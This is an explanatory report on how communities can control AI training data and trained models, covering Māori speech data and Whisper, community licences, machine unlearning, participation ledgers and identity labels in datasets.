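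In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how to use their data and retraining OpenAI's Whisper model without it. Someone replied that only OpenAI had the dataset needed to retrain Whisper, and suggested that users could instead block Māori as an output language. That would leave everything the model had learned in place. Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona answered that Te Hiku didn't want the data itself, but wanted to know what it was and how OpenAI had obtained it.

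OpenAI didn't ask the people who posted Māori audio online whether it could use their recordings, though some of them might have been happy to let it. The community also had no say in what counted as good Māori. Whisper may well be useful to Māori speakers all the same, and Jones agrees that such tools can help revive Indigenous languages.

Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a public speech dataset that developers, including OpenAI, use to test models in many languages. It had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. They read sentences translated from Wikipedia, and the translations contained beginners' grammatical mistakes. As Te Hiku's model got better at recognising the speech of elders born before 1930, its score on FLEURS got worse. A developer who relied on FLEURS might therefore reject the changes Te Hiku wanted most.

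### Three disability organisations write their own licences

Few communities have a broadcaster with its own engineers. Choksi and colleagues worked with three disability organisations that had little legal expertise and wanted AI image generators to portray their members better. Each had put together 400 captioned photographs of its members for training and testing AI. The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, taught the leads about licensing in a webinar, and then helped each one build a licence in an hour-long session.

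They broke licensing down into separate choices about credit, allowed uses, restrictions, sharing and community values. Each lead started by choosing between two standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. Under CC0, the owner gives up all control. CC BY-SA lets people copy and change the work, even commercially, if they credit the source and release their own versions on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA because it seemed to give their communities more control, then added their own conditions.

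| Organisation | Uses allowed | Uses prohibited | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with visual impairments, Kenya | Research, AI training, accessibility, socially beneficial products | Remixing or modifying pictures, defamation, pornography, surveillance, uncredited use | People had turned pictures of disabled people into memes, and many members are children |
| Second organisation | Media, research, education, AI development, perhaps some commercial use | Defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, re-identification | Outsiders were deciding how to portray the community |
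| People with dwarfism | Fair representation of disability and diversity | All use in media, by for-profit organisations, or in the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries | Companies had wanted the community's material to market treatments |

In the third licence, the community added restrictions that a lawyer working alone might miss. A standard ban on "harmful" uses probably wouldn't cover medical research, which most people consider beneficial. The organisation objects to that research because its members don't want anyone to present them as people who need altering. The organisation also named wrestling, circus acts and costumed characters, which have long made a spectacle of people with dwarfism.

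Some of the added clauses contradict the underlying licence. CC BY-SA lets people remix pictures, which the Kenyan organisation forbids, and it allows commercial use, which the dwarfism organisation largely forbids. Creative Commons doesn't let people use its name for a licence whose terms they have changed. A company accused of misuse could argue that it relied on the standard terms. The Kenyan licence also allows AI training but bans modification, so it is unclear whether an image generator may produce new pictures based on the photographs.

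The leads couldn't keep the pictures private, because the organisations' contracts called for open release of the finished datasets. The researchers also offered only two licences as starting points, CC0 and CC BY-SA. Creative Commons has other licences that prohibit commercial use or modified versions, and these would have suited two of the organisations better.

The project leads doubted that anyone would enforce the licences. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether her organisation or Hugging Face would have to check. The lead of the dwarfism organisation was somewhat reassured by her belief that Hugging Face users already know about licences. All three organisations could now state clearly what they did not allow, but none had a way to find out whether people complied.

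### What it takes to enforce a licence

Copying someone's work without permission is normally illegal. A copyright licence gives that permission on certain conditions, so it can't control anything people may already do without permission. For example, nobody holds copyright in the Māori language, although people can hold it in particular recordings. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, so an organisation usually has to get the rights from them before it can license the picture.

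A community's control also depends on whether training a model requires permission. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which US law allows without the owner's consent, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement covered only books with a registered US copyright, and few community archives register their recordings. If courts treat training as fair use, a developer that obtained material lawfully can train on it even if the licence forbids that.

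A contract such as Te Hiku's signed agreement can go further than copyright, because people can promise not to do things that the law would otherwise allow. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a university signed the agreement and a student leaked the data, Te Hiku could sue the university, but it would have no contract with a start-up that found the file online.

The community also has to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit. A generator trained on billions of pictures may give no sign that 400 of them came from a disability organisation. A developer that cared only about money could compare the value of the data with what it expected to lose:

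expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × chance that the community sues × chance that it wins × damages

Suppose a community has a 10% chance of detecting a breach of its data licence, a 20% chance of suing if it detects one, and a 50% chance of winning $1 million if it sues. The developer's expected cost from a breach is then only $10,000. Under the same licence, that cost would rise to $80,000 if developers had to publish their sources and the chance of detection rose to 80%. It would rise to $320,000 if a legal fund also raised the chance of a lawsuit to 80%.

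Garrido-Merchán describes the rules that the economist Elinor Ostrom found in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. These communities decided who could use the resource and how, appointed monitors, and punished rule-breakers in proportion to the offence. The disability organisations' licences set rules but lack monitors and penalties. Choksi and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face could help by recording who downloads a dataset, documenting misuse and handling takedown requests.

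### Developers who never ask

Te Hiku could refuse the companies that approached it with offers. OpenAI didn't approach Te Hiku, and instead used software to collect, or scrape, audio from the web. Te Hiku can veto direct access to its own archive, but it can't stop a developer from using Māori speech that other people have put online.

A veto that companies can ignore can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose ten companies want to build a Māori voice assistant. Nine ask for recordings and accept the community's refusal, but the tenth scrapes what it needs. That company gets the whole market, which gives the other nine a reason not to ask next time.

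Communities can respond by keeping their data off the open web. Te Hiku points out that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to create new works from it. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) advises communities not to store data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Āhau, a Māori technology company, offers an app in which families can record their genealogies. The app encrypts the records on the families' own devices, and Āhau keeps no copy. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, June 2026) reported plans for a Māori-run storage network, independent of the government's sites.

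These systems work without a court, but they suit material that can be kept private, such as a family's genealogy, better than music and broadcasts, which need an audience. Husband (2026), in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*, reports that AI companies have used well-known New Zealand and Australian songs without permission.

The law could instead require developers to get permission before using a community's data. EU copyright law does roughly the opposite for commercial developers, because it lets them mine material they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has opted out. This leaves the work of refusing to the people with the least legal help. If the law required permission first, developers could not use a community's data by default, even if the community had never heard of them. Someone would still have to decide who could give permission for a whole language, and the law would need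 to cover models built abroad.

In November 2026, Māori technologists were still arguing that Māori should keep control of their data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Amber Craig warned at an Indigenous Tech Summit workshop against giving data to companies that "don't care about us". Better storage could protect future recordings by Māori organisations, but not the 1,381 hours that OpenAI has already used.

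## What control is left once a model has been trained?

If OpenAI deleted its 1,381 hours of Māori audio, Whisper would still transcribe Māori just as it does now. The recordings changed the model during training, and it runs without them. A community that wants to withdraw its data after training has to get the model changed or stop people from using it.

### Why deleting a record isn't enough

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start random. During training, a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why nobody can simply reverse the adjustment that one record caused. Each update starts from the weights that all the earlier updates produced, so a record that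 comes up early affects every later step. The program also picks its batches at random, so two runs on the same data give different weights.

Machine unlearning covers all methods for removing the influence of particular training data from a model already trained. Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard for it. If *D* is the rest of the data and *d* is the part someone withdraws, then:

possible models after training on *D* and *d*, then unlearning *d* = possible models after training on *D* alone

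Each possible model must also be as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the deleted data. Even after perfect unlearning, if one of the 700 migrants who let the benefits agency train on their files withdrew, her score would probably change little. If all 700 withdrew together, the model might lose the pattern it had learned about them.

### Retraining the whole model, or one part of it

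The surest way to remove someone's data from a trained model is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is expensive. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights, on 512 high-end chips for three days. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or roughly $92,000 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A developer could save money by retraining once a quarter for everyone who had withdrawn, but the withdrawn data would stay in use until the next retraining.

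Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way. The developer splits the training data into separate "shards", trains a small model on each, and lets the small models vote on every answer. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can also feed in each shard a slice at a time and save the weights after each slice, then restart from the last save before the record appeared. They tested this with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

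| Task | Records withdrawn | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | About 19 points |

On the ImageNet task, starting from a model already trained on other data cut the loss to about 2 points.

The method suits scattered individuals better than communities. If 60 people withdraw and their records are spread at random, the developer can expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), or about 19, of the 20 small models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once withdrawals reach about three times the number of shards, as they do here. They also tried grouping the records that people seemed most likely to withdraw. A developer could put all of a community's records in one shard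 to make withdrawal easy, but those records would then influence only one of the 20 models' votes.

Shi and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their system, FlexOlmo, is a mixture of experts, a model made of several modules and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. Each data owner takes a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains one new module beside it on their own computers. The owner then shares the module but not the data. An owner can withdraw by having the module and its router entry deleted, which requires no retraining.

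The researchers used seven collections, such as news and computer code, to stand in for private archives. Adding the seven modules raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well on everything else. Ai2 (2025), the research institute that led the project, quotes a journalist who compared removing data from an ordinary model to recovering the eggs from a finished cake. Ai2 also reports that a Danish team has since independently extended the design in a system called FlexMoRE.

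This is the most convincing technical means of withdrawal so far, but it would be hard for a small community to use. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Te Hiku Media's first 400 hours of Māori speech would come to about 4 million words at an ordinary speaking pace. The community would also need a system built this way and would have to join it before training. If the public model had already been trained on the community's material from the web, deleting the module would not remove that material's influence.

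### Editing the finished model

Developers who can't afford to retrain a model can use approximate unlearning, which alters the existing weights. A common method trains the model a little further so that it gets the withdrawn material wrong, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Researchers evaluate the result by comparing it with a model trained without the material. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) describes a statistical test on the two models' answers that counts unlearning as successful if it finds no clear difference. But someone has to train the comparison model, and a developer who already had one wouldn't need approximate unlearning.

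Recent evidence is fairly discouraging. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey published in January, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. Several papers from 2026 recovered material that models had supposedly lost:

- *GRIP* (2026) found that existing methods for mixture-of-experts models often steer the router away from the modules that hold the knowledge. Someone with full access to the model can force it to use those modules and get the knowledge back.
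- *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) showed that good scores on ordinary questions create a false sense of security, because those tests don't check whether cleverly worded prompts can recover the same material.
- *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered private information from the scores a model gives to each possible next word, without further training or a look at its inner workings.

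Approximate unlearning may still be worth having. If a chatbot stops repeating a family's genealogy to ordinary users, the family is better off, even if a determined attacker could still extract it. But a developer who offers this to a community should describe it as making the information harder to get, not as deleting it.

### What outsiders can check

A community with access to a model can test whether it reproduces the community's material. Shi and colleagues ran such a test on 10,000 mathematical documents. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from an ordinary model with extra training on the mathematical collection, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics module. The test also counted 0.1% as extracted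 from a model that had never trained on them, apparently because some openings have only one obvious continuation.

A community that tried 1,000 of its texts and got one match would have found about what chance predicts. If it got no matches, it would have learned only that those prompts didn't work. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that testing cannot certify that information is unrecoverable, and recommends at least trying to recover it in several ways, such as in different languages and scripts. A developer who tests only in English might find nothing and miss what the model still reveals when asked in Māori.

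Having the weights wouldn't let a community confirm that its data had been removed either. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, models trained on different data can have the same weights, and models trained on the same data can have different ones. They treat retraining from scratch as a certificate of removal, but they assume that the developer is honest about having retrained. To check, a community would need an auditor who could inspect the list of training files and the logs of the new run. Benefits claimants, who can't query the agency's fraud model, would depend entirely on that auditor.

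### Storage, circulation and learning

Even perfect unlearning would only let people withdraw their data, without giving those who stay any say over the model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers at which a creative community can hold power. Storage covers where the files are and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which they move, such as credit, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model, on what data and under what conditions, and who then holds, changes and shares the result. The paper finds that artists have established control over storage and circulation, but that their control over learning has usually been limited to consenting to training.

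The TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative that artists formed after their gallery dissolved in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system. Members can withdraw a work from the archive, but Perry and colleagues note that they have no way to withdraw it from a model trained on it. FlexOlmo suggests that engineers could build one, at least for text.

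Keeping data local gives people little control over the model trained on it. In federated learning, which Google uses for its Gboard phone keyboard, each phone computes an update from its owner's typing and sends the update, but not the messages themselves, to a central server. The server combines the updates into one model, which Google controls.

The Choral Data Trust took consent more seriously than almost any other AI project. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for training AI, and 15 community choirs from across the UK recorded it. Herndon and Dryhurst then worked with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at Stability AI to train models for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024.

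*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger et al., 2024) describes how the gallery consulted the singers. An independent data steward held online meetings about how training worked, then ran a survey and a vote on future uses. Some singers found it "dehumanising" to hear their performances called data. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training models on the recordings, a difference that a single yes-or-no consent form would have hidden.

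Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted. Of these, 90% agreed to share the recordings with users who followed the licence, and about 80% favoured non-commercial uses that credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. The licence that Serpentine (2025) wrote for the dataset largely follows their wishes. It allows developers to train models for non-commercial purposes, and requires them to release any model they publish under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms.

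If a developer breaks the licence, it must delete every copy of the recordings, but the licence doesn't require it to delete the models. The clause that stops companies from selling a choral model also makes the model very hard to withdraw, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. Once a developer has published the model as the licence requires, anyone who follows the terms can keep using it, even if the choirs later change their minds.

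Perry and colleagues write that the choirs consented to training but don't decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition. The gallery's page *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* is more positive, and presents the experiment as a way of distributing power between contributors and users of the data. The singers did influence the terms for later models, which is more than most contributors get. But a developer that wants to use the recordings commercially applies to Serpentine, which can grant or refuse permission under the licence. A separate agreement with the singers limits the permitted uses. Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) sensibly puts "Trust" in inverted commas, since the choirs were consulted but the gallery holds the veto.

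### The Participation Ledger

The choirs had no standing way to object to a new version of the model. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes one for public bodies, called the Participation Ledger. It is a shared record that connects what people said to what engineers changed, and it can give community representatives the power to switch a function off. His main example is a city that uses an image generator in planning workshops:

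1. Participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade lack a continuous path for wheelchairs. A steward records this as a contribution, along with the terms on consent, privacy, payment and reuse.
2. Engineers rewrite the shared prompt and add a rule that requires ramps and continuous paths. Their entry for the change must cite the contribution behind it.
3. The complaint becomes a test that anyone can replay, made up of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the participants define.
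4. Version 1 of the model passes the test, and the city turns on image generation.
5. Version 2 fails the same test. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until engineers have fixed the problem and the model passes again.
6. The people behind the test receive a credit for catching the fault, which the city can convert into payment.

The replayable test is probably the best idea here. Engineers can run a test on every update, whereas workshop findings usually end up in a report that nobody consults when the next version arrives. A voucher also has most of the features of a veto set out earlier: a holder, an object, a trigger and a duration.

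The override is its weak point, because a voucher works only within what Mushkani calls an adoption boundary, the part of the system that the adopting organisation controls. The city can pause its own tool but can't make the model's developer change anything. The city also has to agree to obey vouchers, because the ledger can't force it to. In the example, the steward is a workshop facilitator, and residents who disagreed with her would need some way to replace her.

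The log makes later edits and deletions easy to detect, but it can't reveal a complaint that nobody entered. Mushkani also warns that people could submit worthless tests to earn credits, and that a record of who objected to what could help an organisation punish the objectors.

Mushkani specifies the ledger but reports no deployment of it. He based it on documents from four urban projects, most of them in Montréal. Only one stated how it paid participants, and none fully recorded which contributions had led to which changes. To check feasibility, he only wrote a data format and confirmed that sample entries fitted it. It is still unknown whether a city would pause a tool in the middle of a consultation because a steward asked it to.

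### Participation in general-purpose models

A city's planning tool has a limited purpose and a recognisable set of users, but a foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general model that other organisations adapt to thousands of purposes. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in building these models and concluded that such attempts run into a "participatory ceiling".

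One reason they give is that companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. In Anthropic's experiment with public rules for a chatbot, for example, the company's staff kept the proposals that drew wide agreement and dropped the more divisive ones. The other reason is that people know most about their own circumstances, but with a universal model they have to debate abstractions. This would be a problem even if a company were willing to share control. A teacher can say much more about an AI tutor in her classroom than about whether a model should value respect over clarity.

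Suresh and colleagues therefore want to place much of the community's power in a layer between the foundation and the finished applications, which they call the "subfloor". Organisations in one field, such as patients' groups, unions or local governments, would own shared data, adapted models, tests and complaint procedures. The applications, or "surface", would build on these.

In one health-care example, clinics want software that transcribes conversations with patients. A group in a mainly Black community collects recordings of African American speech and asks Black midwives which errors would be dangerous. A group of Asian American immigrants does the same for its own accents and for mental health. Together they adapt one speech model and audit it regularly. Each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether to use it. No clinic has to collect all the data itself, and participants discuss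 subjects they know.

A subfloor can also bargain with the companies below it. In another example, a media union pools its members' articles and demands that developers either pay for them or remove them from their training data. A single newspaper or journalist would have much less leverage.

All the examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the foundation's biases, and that a layered system makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm. A subfloor with a very broad scope, such as the whole English language, could concentrate power again. It would also need a lot of unpaid work from people who are already short of time.

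Later projects have produced some parts of a subfloor. FlexOlmo's modules would let a group of hospitals own and remove its contribution to a shared model, although Shi and colleagues tested them on simulated archives, not with real owners. The Participation Ledger would let a public body keep its tests when it changes suppliers. Neither is a working subfloor that affected people run, and in September 2026 Perry and colleagues still described control of the trained model as an open problem.

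### Licences, contracts and hosting

Once a model exists, communities and their allies can try to control its use through licences, through buyers' contracts, or by running it on their own servers. Whether they succeed depends heavily on whether the developer has released the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model privately.

| Method | While the developer keeps the weights | After open release |
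|---|---|---|
| Use licence | Forbids some uses and can require the same terms for adapted models | The terms still apply, but someone has to find and sue each violator |
| Procurement contract | The buyer can demand tests, records and a power to pause | The buyer can still refuse to use the model; other users are unaffected |
| Hosting | The host can block users, monitor requests and switch functions off | The host controls only its own service |

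Hosting a model gives the most direct control because the host can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, as an API provider can. Garrido-Merchán counts decisions about releasing or withholding weights as a form of governance, alongside licences and norms. A community that can't afford servers has to rely on a company's, and that company then has the final say.

Open release mostly ends this kind of control. A developer that removes a community's data can publish a cleaned version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep it. FlexOlmo's guarantee of removal likewise covers only the copies from which someone has removed the module. Open weights also give everyone the full access that *GRIP*'s attack requires, so unlearning that only hides knowledge offers little protection.

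Procurement contracts are less affected, because they govern what the buyer does, wherever the model came from. Mushkani's template would require suppliers to deliver an updated ledger with every release, and would treat a missing one as a breach of contract. An agency could go further and promise claimants that it won't use any scoring model, bought or downloaded, that fails their tests. This would protect claimants from the agency that can stop their payments, but it wouldn't protect a chorister whose voice someone imitates at home with a downloaded model.

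## How can data record identities that people define and may change?

If a benefits agency promises not to use any scoring model that fails claimants' tests, whoever applies those tests has to know which claimants belong to which group. Claimants or other people may supply these group labels, and labels from either source can be wrong or go out of date.

### Who supplies the label

A self-identified category is a group label that a person chooses for herself, while an ascribed category is one that an observer, an institution or a model assigns to her. People have first-person authority over matters such as gender, so an agency should normally use their own descriptions when it writes to or about them. But discrimination often depends on how others see them.

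A word like "race" can refer to several things. Andrus and Villeneuve, drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguish the race a person identifies with, the race she selects on a form, the race others take her to be, and the race she believes others take her to be. An audit's result can depend on which of these it uses.

Suppose investigators at the invented agency wrongly flag 30% of the honest applicants they believe are from an ethnic minority, and 10% of other honest applicants.

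| Honest applicants | Describe themselves as minority | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators see them as minority | 18 of 60 flagged | 12 of 40 flagged | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Investigators do not | 2 of 20 flagged | 8 of 80 flagged | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Total | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 120 (17%) | 40 of 200 |

The gap is 20 percentage points when investigators classify the applicants, but only 8 when applicants classify themselves. It shrinks because some of the people the investigators distrust don't consider themselves a minority. An auditor needs the first figure to learn whether investigators discriminate and the second to learn how people who identify as a minority fare.

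To get the perceived labels, the agency could show reviewers a sample of surnames and ask what they would assume. It should use their guesses only for the audit and keep them out of claimants' files. It could also ask claimants how officials usually see them. This gives claimants more control, but they may not know what a particular investigator thought. Many US analysts instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. This is also ascription, and Andrus and Villeneuve point out that the usual method can't distinguish groups more finely than six census categories.

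Auditors sometimes need a third kind of information, about what a system could detect. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a collection of photographs that Sony AI built for testing image software. Face-detection programs did worse on people who reported using the pronoun "he" than on those who reported "she". For one program, a significant cause was a visible feature: people who reported "he" more often had no visible hair, usually because they were bald.

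FHIBE also has a sensible rule for disagreements. A checker who thought someone had misdescribed a visible feature, such as hair colour, could add a second label but couldn't overwrite the first. Checkers had no say over pronouns.

### How to ask

A question about identity can offer a fixed list, let people pick several answers, or leave a blank box. Any of these can include "prefer not to say".

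| Format | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | Easy to count and compare with other data | People with overlapping identities have to leave something out |
| Several choices from a list | Records overlapping identities | Analysts must decide how to count someone who belongs to two groups |
| Free text | People can use their own words | Someone has to group the answers before calculating rates |
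| "Prefer not to say" | People can avoid a risky disclosure | Those most at risk may be the most likely to choose it |

*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight collections of recorded speech ask about gender. Common Voice, where anyone can donate recordings online, makes people choose one of male, female, non-binary or transgender. A trans woman therefore can't choose both "female" and "transgender", and the list could imply that trans women aren't women. When another project let people describe themselves freely, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine identities.

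Letting people pick several answers solves this problem but makes counting harder. Xiang and colleagues count a person in every ancestry group they select, but the right rule depends on the category. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, thinks double counting can be informative for multiracial people but warns that counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful.

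The easiest way to handle free-text answers is to put every unusual one in a single residual group. FHIBE codes such answers as "Not Listed" and keeps the original wording private. This protects people, but the group's members may have little in common, or the group may hide a large community that the list omitted. Wang notes that 97% of the people in the US census category "some other race" in 2000 were Hispanic.

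An agency could instead group free-text answers with the approval of the people who wrote them. Suppose some claimants describe their gender as "non-binary", "agender", "genderqueer" or "trans masc":

1. An analyst proposes groups for one stated purpose, such as testing whether the model wrongly flags people whose documents show different genders.
2. A panel of people who use these descriptions reviews the proposal, and can rename, split or reject a group.
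3. Each claimant sees where the analyst has put her answer and can move it or withdraw it.
4. The agency publishes the grouping rules but not the individual answers, and starts again if it wants to use the data for another purpose.

If the panel and a claimant disagree about her gender, her choice should prevail, because the panel has no more authority over it than the agency does. This process would take much longer than a drop-down menu, so it makes most sense for categories where the menu misclassifies many people.

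People who choose "prefer not to say" still belong to some group, so leaving them out can distort that group's measured rate. Suppose 60 honest claimants say they are trans and the model flags 12 of them, or 20%. Another 20 decline to answer, and the model flags 10 of those. If the only trans people among those 20 are the 10 the model didn't flag, the true rate for trans claimants is 12 of 70, or 17%. If they are the 10 it did flag, the rate is 22 of 70, or 31%. The agency should publish the range of 17% to 31% rather than drop the 20 people and report 20%.

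### Queer voices in speech datasets

Developers test voice assistants and transcription software on recordings labelled by gender, accent or age to check that they work for everyone. Sheppard and colleagues audited six English-language speech datasets that developers might use to look for bias. They could measure queer representation only through gender, because datasets seldom record sexual orientation.

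| Dataset | Speakers | Gender labels | Queer representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | Four fixed choices | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | Five fixed choices | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Male or female | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Speakers' own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0% |

The 0.82% in the Edinburgh collection is one person.

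The zero for Common Voice can't mean that no trans or non-binary people took part, since even 1% of its speakers would be about 950 people. They more likely chose another label or skipped the question, perhaps because identifying openly as queer increases the risk of discrimination and surveillance, as Sheppard and colleagues point out. A larger dataset won't fix this if people don't trust its collectors with the information.

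Some evidence suggests that speech software works less well for them. Sheppard and colleagues describe a study of an earlier release of Common Voice, in which every model tested performed worse for speakers who had labelled their gender "other". But the study had only 8 to 86 such speakers per language, so its researchers treated the result as preliminary.

Meta paid people to record Fairspeech, a speech dataset made specifically for testing fairness, and some of them identified as non-binary. According to Sheppard and colleagues, who also work at Meta, the dataset's creators left these speakers out because there were too few, and to avoid showing "skewed results". A developer who tests a product on Fairspeech therefore can't find out whether it works badly for non-binary people.

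Researchers who belong to the queer community have had more success on a small scale. The MAGES corpus contains recordings of 14 speakers who don't identify within the gender binary, recruited through word of mouth and social media. Anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain how they will use them. This is a reasonable precaution, because voices are hard to anonymise and a developer could use a large public collection of labelled queer voices to build software that guesses who is queer. However, 14 speakers are too few to measure most differences in error rates.

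### What people can change in FHIBE

FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people in the photographs provided most of the labels. Sony AI asked for pronouns instead of gender because people are more likely to use their pronouns publicly. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" about pronouns, disability, pregnancy and detailed ancestry (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony AI releases figures on disability and pregnancy only as totals.

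Each photograph has its own labels for everything except ancestry, because most attributes can change. Participants could submit old pictures, some from as early as 2011, so one person's pronouns could differ between two photographs. Separate labels are more accurate, but the public files also link all the photographs of the same person, so someone who entered different pronouns for different years could reveal a transition. Participants can avoid this by choosing labels they are comfortable making public, but this makes the data somewhat less accurate.

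Anyone in FHIBE can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep the payment. Sony AI has promised to handle requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version without the withdrawn material, tells everyone who downloaded the old version to delete it, and replaces the withdrawn photograph with a similar one if possible. This goes further than most datasets do, but it depends on users deleting the old version when told to. Withdrawal also doesn't affect software already built with the data, and removing data from a trained model is hard. The right belongs to individuals, so a community can't withdraw its members' photographs together.

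Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to about $74 for each published photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted fraud. They removed 3,848 images because they had reason to doubt that the people who submitted them were the people in them. Sony AI accepted the pronouns people gave, since nobody can check those from a photograph.

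### When a group has twelve members

Suppose the agency's model wrongly flags 3 of 12 honest trans claimants. That is 25%, but one more or one fewer would change it by eight points. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One method that suits small groups is the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

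Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 of 12, the interval is about 9% to 53%. With 300 of 1,200, also 25%, it is about 23% to 28%. If the model wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, the result of 3 in 12 is compatible with no disparity or with a rate five times as high.

Auditors often leave small groups out for this reason. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people. Wang reports that New York City lets audits of automated hiring tools exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, a group of 180 falls below the threshold. Yet if a tool wrongly rejected 45 of them, the interval for that error rate would be about 19% to 32%, narrow enough to be useful. For very small groups, an agency can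 publish the wide interval and say that it doesn't know the rate, which is more honest than dropping the group.

It can also combine several years of results. If the model flags 9 of 36 trans claimants over three years, the interval shrinks to between 14% and 41%. This works only if the model and how staff use it haven't changed much.

Pooling different groups is riskier because the combined figure can hide a higher error rate in one of them. For example, if the model wrongly flags 8 of 160 Asian claimants (5%) and 12 of 40 Pacific Islander claimants (30%), the combined rate is 20 of 200, or 10%.

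Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, trained several fairness algorithms on US census data, dividing the same population into coarser or finer groups. The best division depended on the algorithm and was hard to predict. The paper recommends that developers experiment with the groups they use for training but evaluate the result on as many groups as they know about. It also suggests that a model with few examples of Black women could, in specific circumstances, learn from patterns among Black men, which might improve its predictions. However, an auditor shouldn't assume that the two groups are alike when checking whether the model treats them differently.

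With only 12 people, the agency could also talk to them. Suppose all three flagged claimants had recently changed their names, and the model had treated the mismatch with the names on their bank accounts as a sign of fraud. The agency could fix that fault without knowing whether the true rate was 9% or 53%. Interviews can explain a fault that a larger table of error rates might not, though they can't show how common it is.

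Publishing results for 12 people can expose them. If a report says that a small town has two trans claimants and that the model flagged both, neighbours may work out who they are. The agency could publish only national figures and let an auditor the claimants trust see the local ones.

### A record that allows for change

A time-varying category is a label that can change for one person, or whose meaning changes in society. Wang points out that categories change in different ways. Age changes predictably, so recording a date of birth is enough. Gender can change unpredictably. A person's race usually stays the same but can depend on context.

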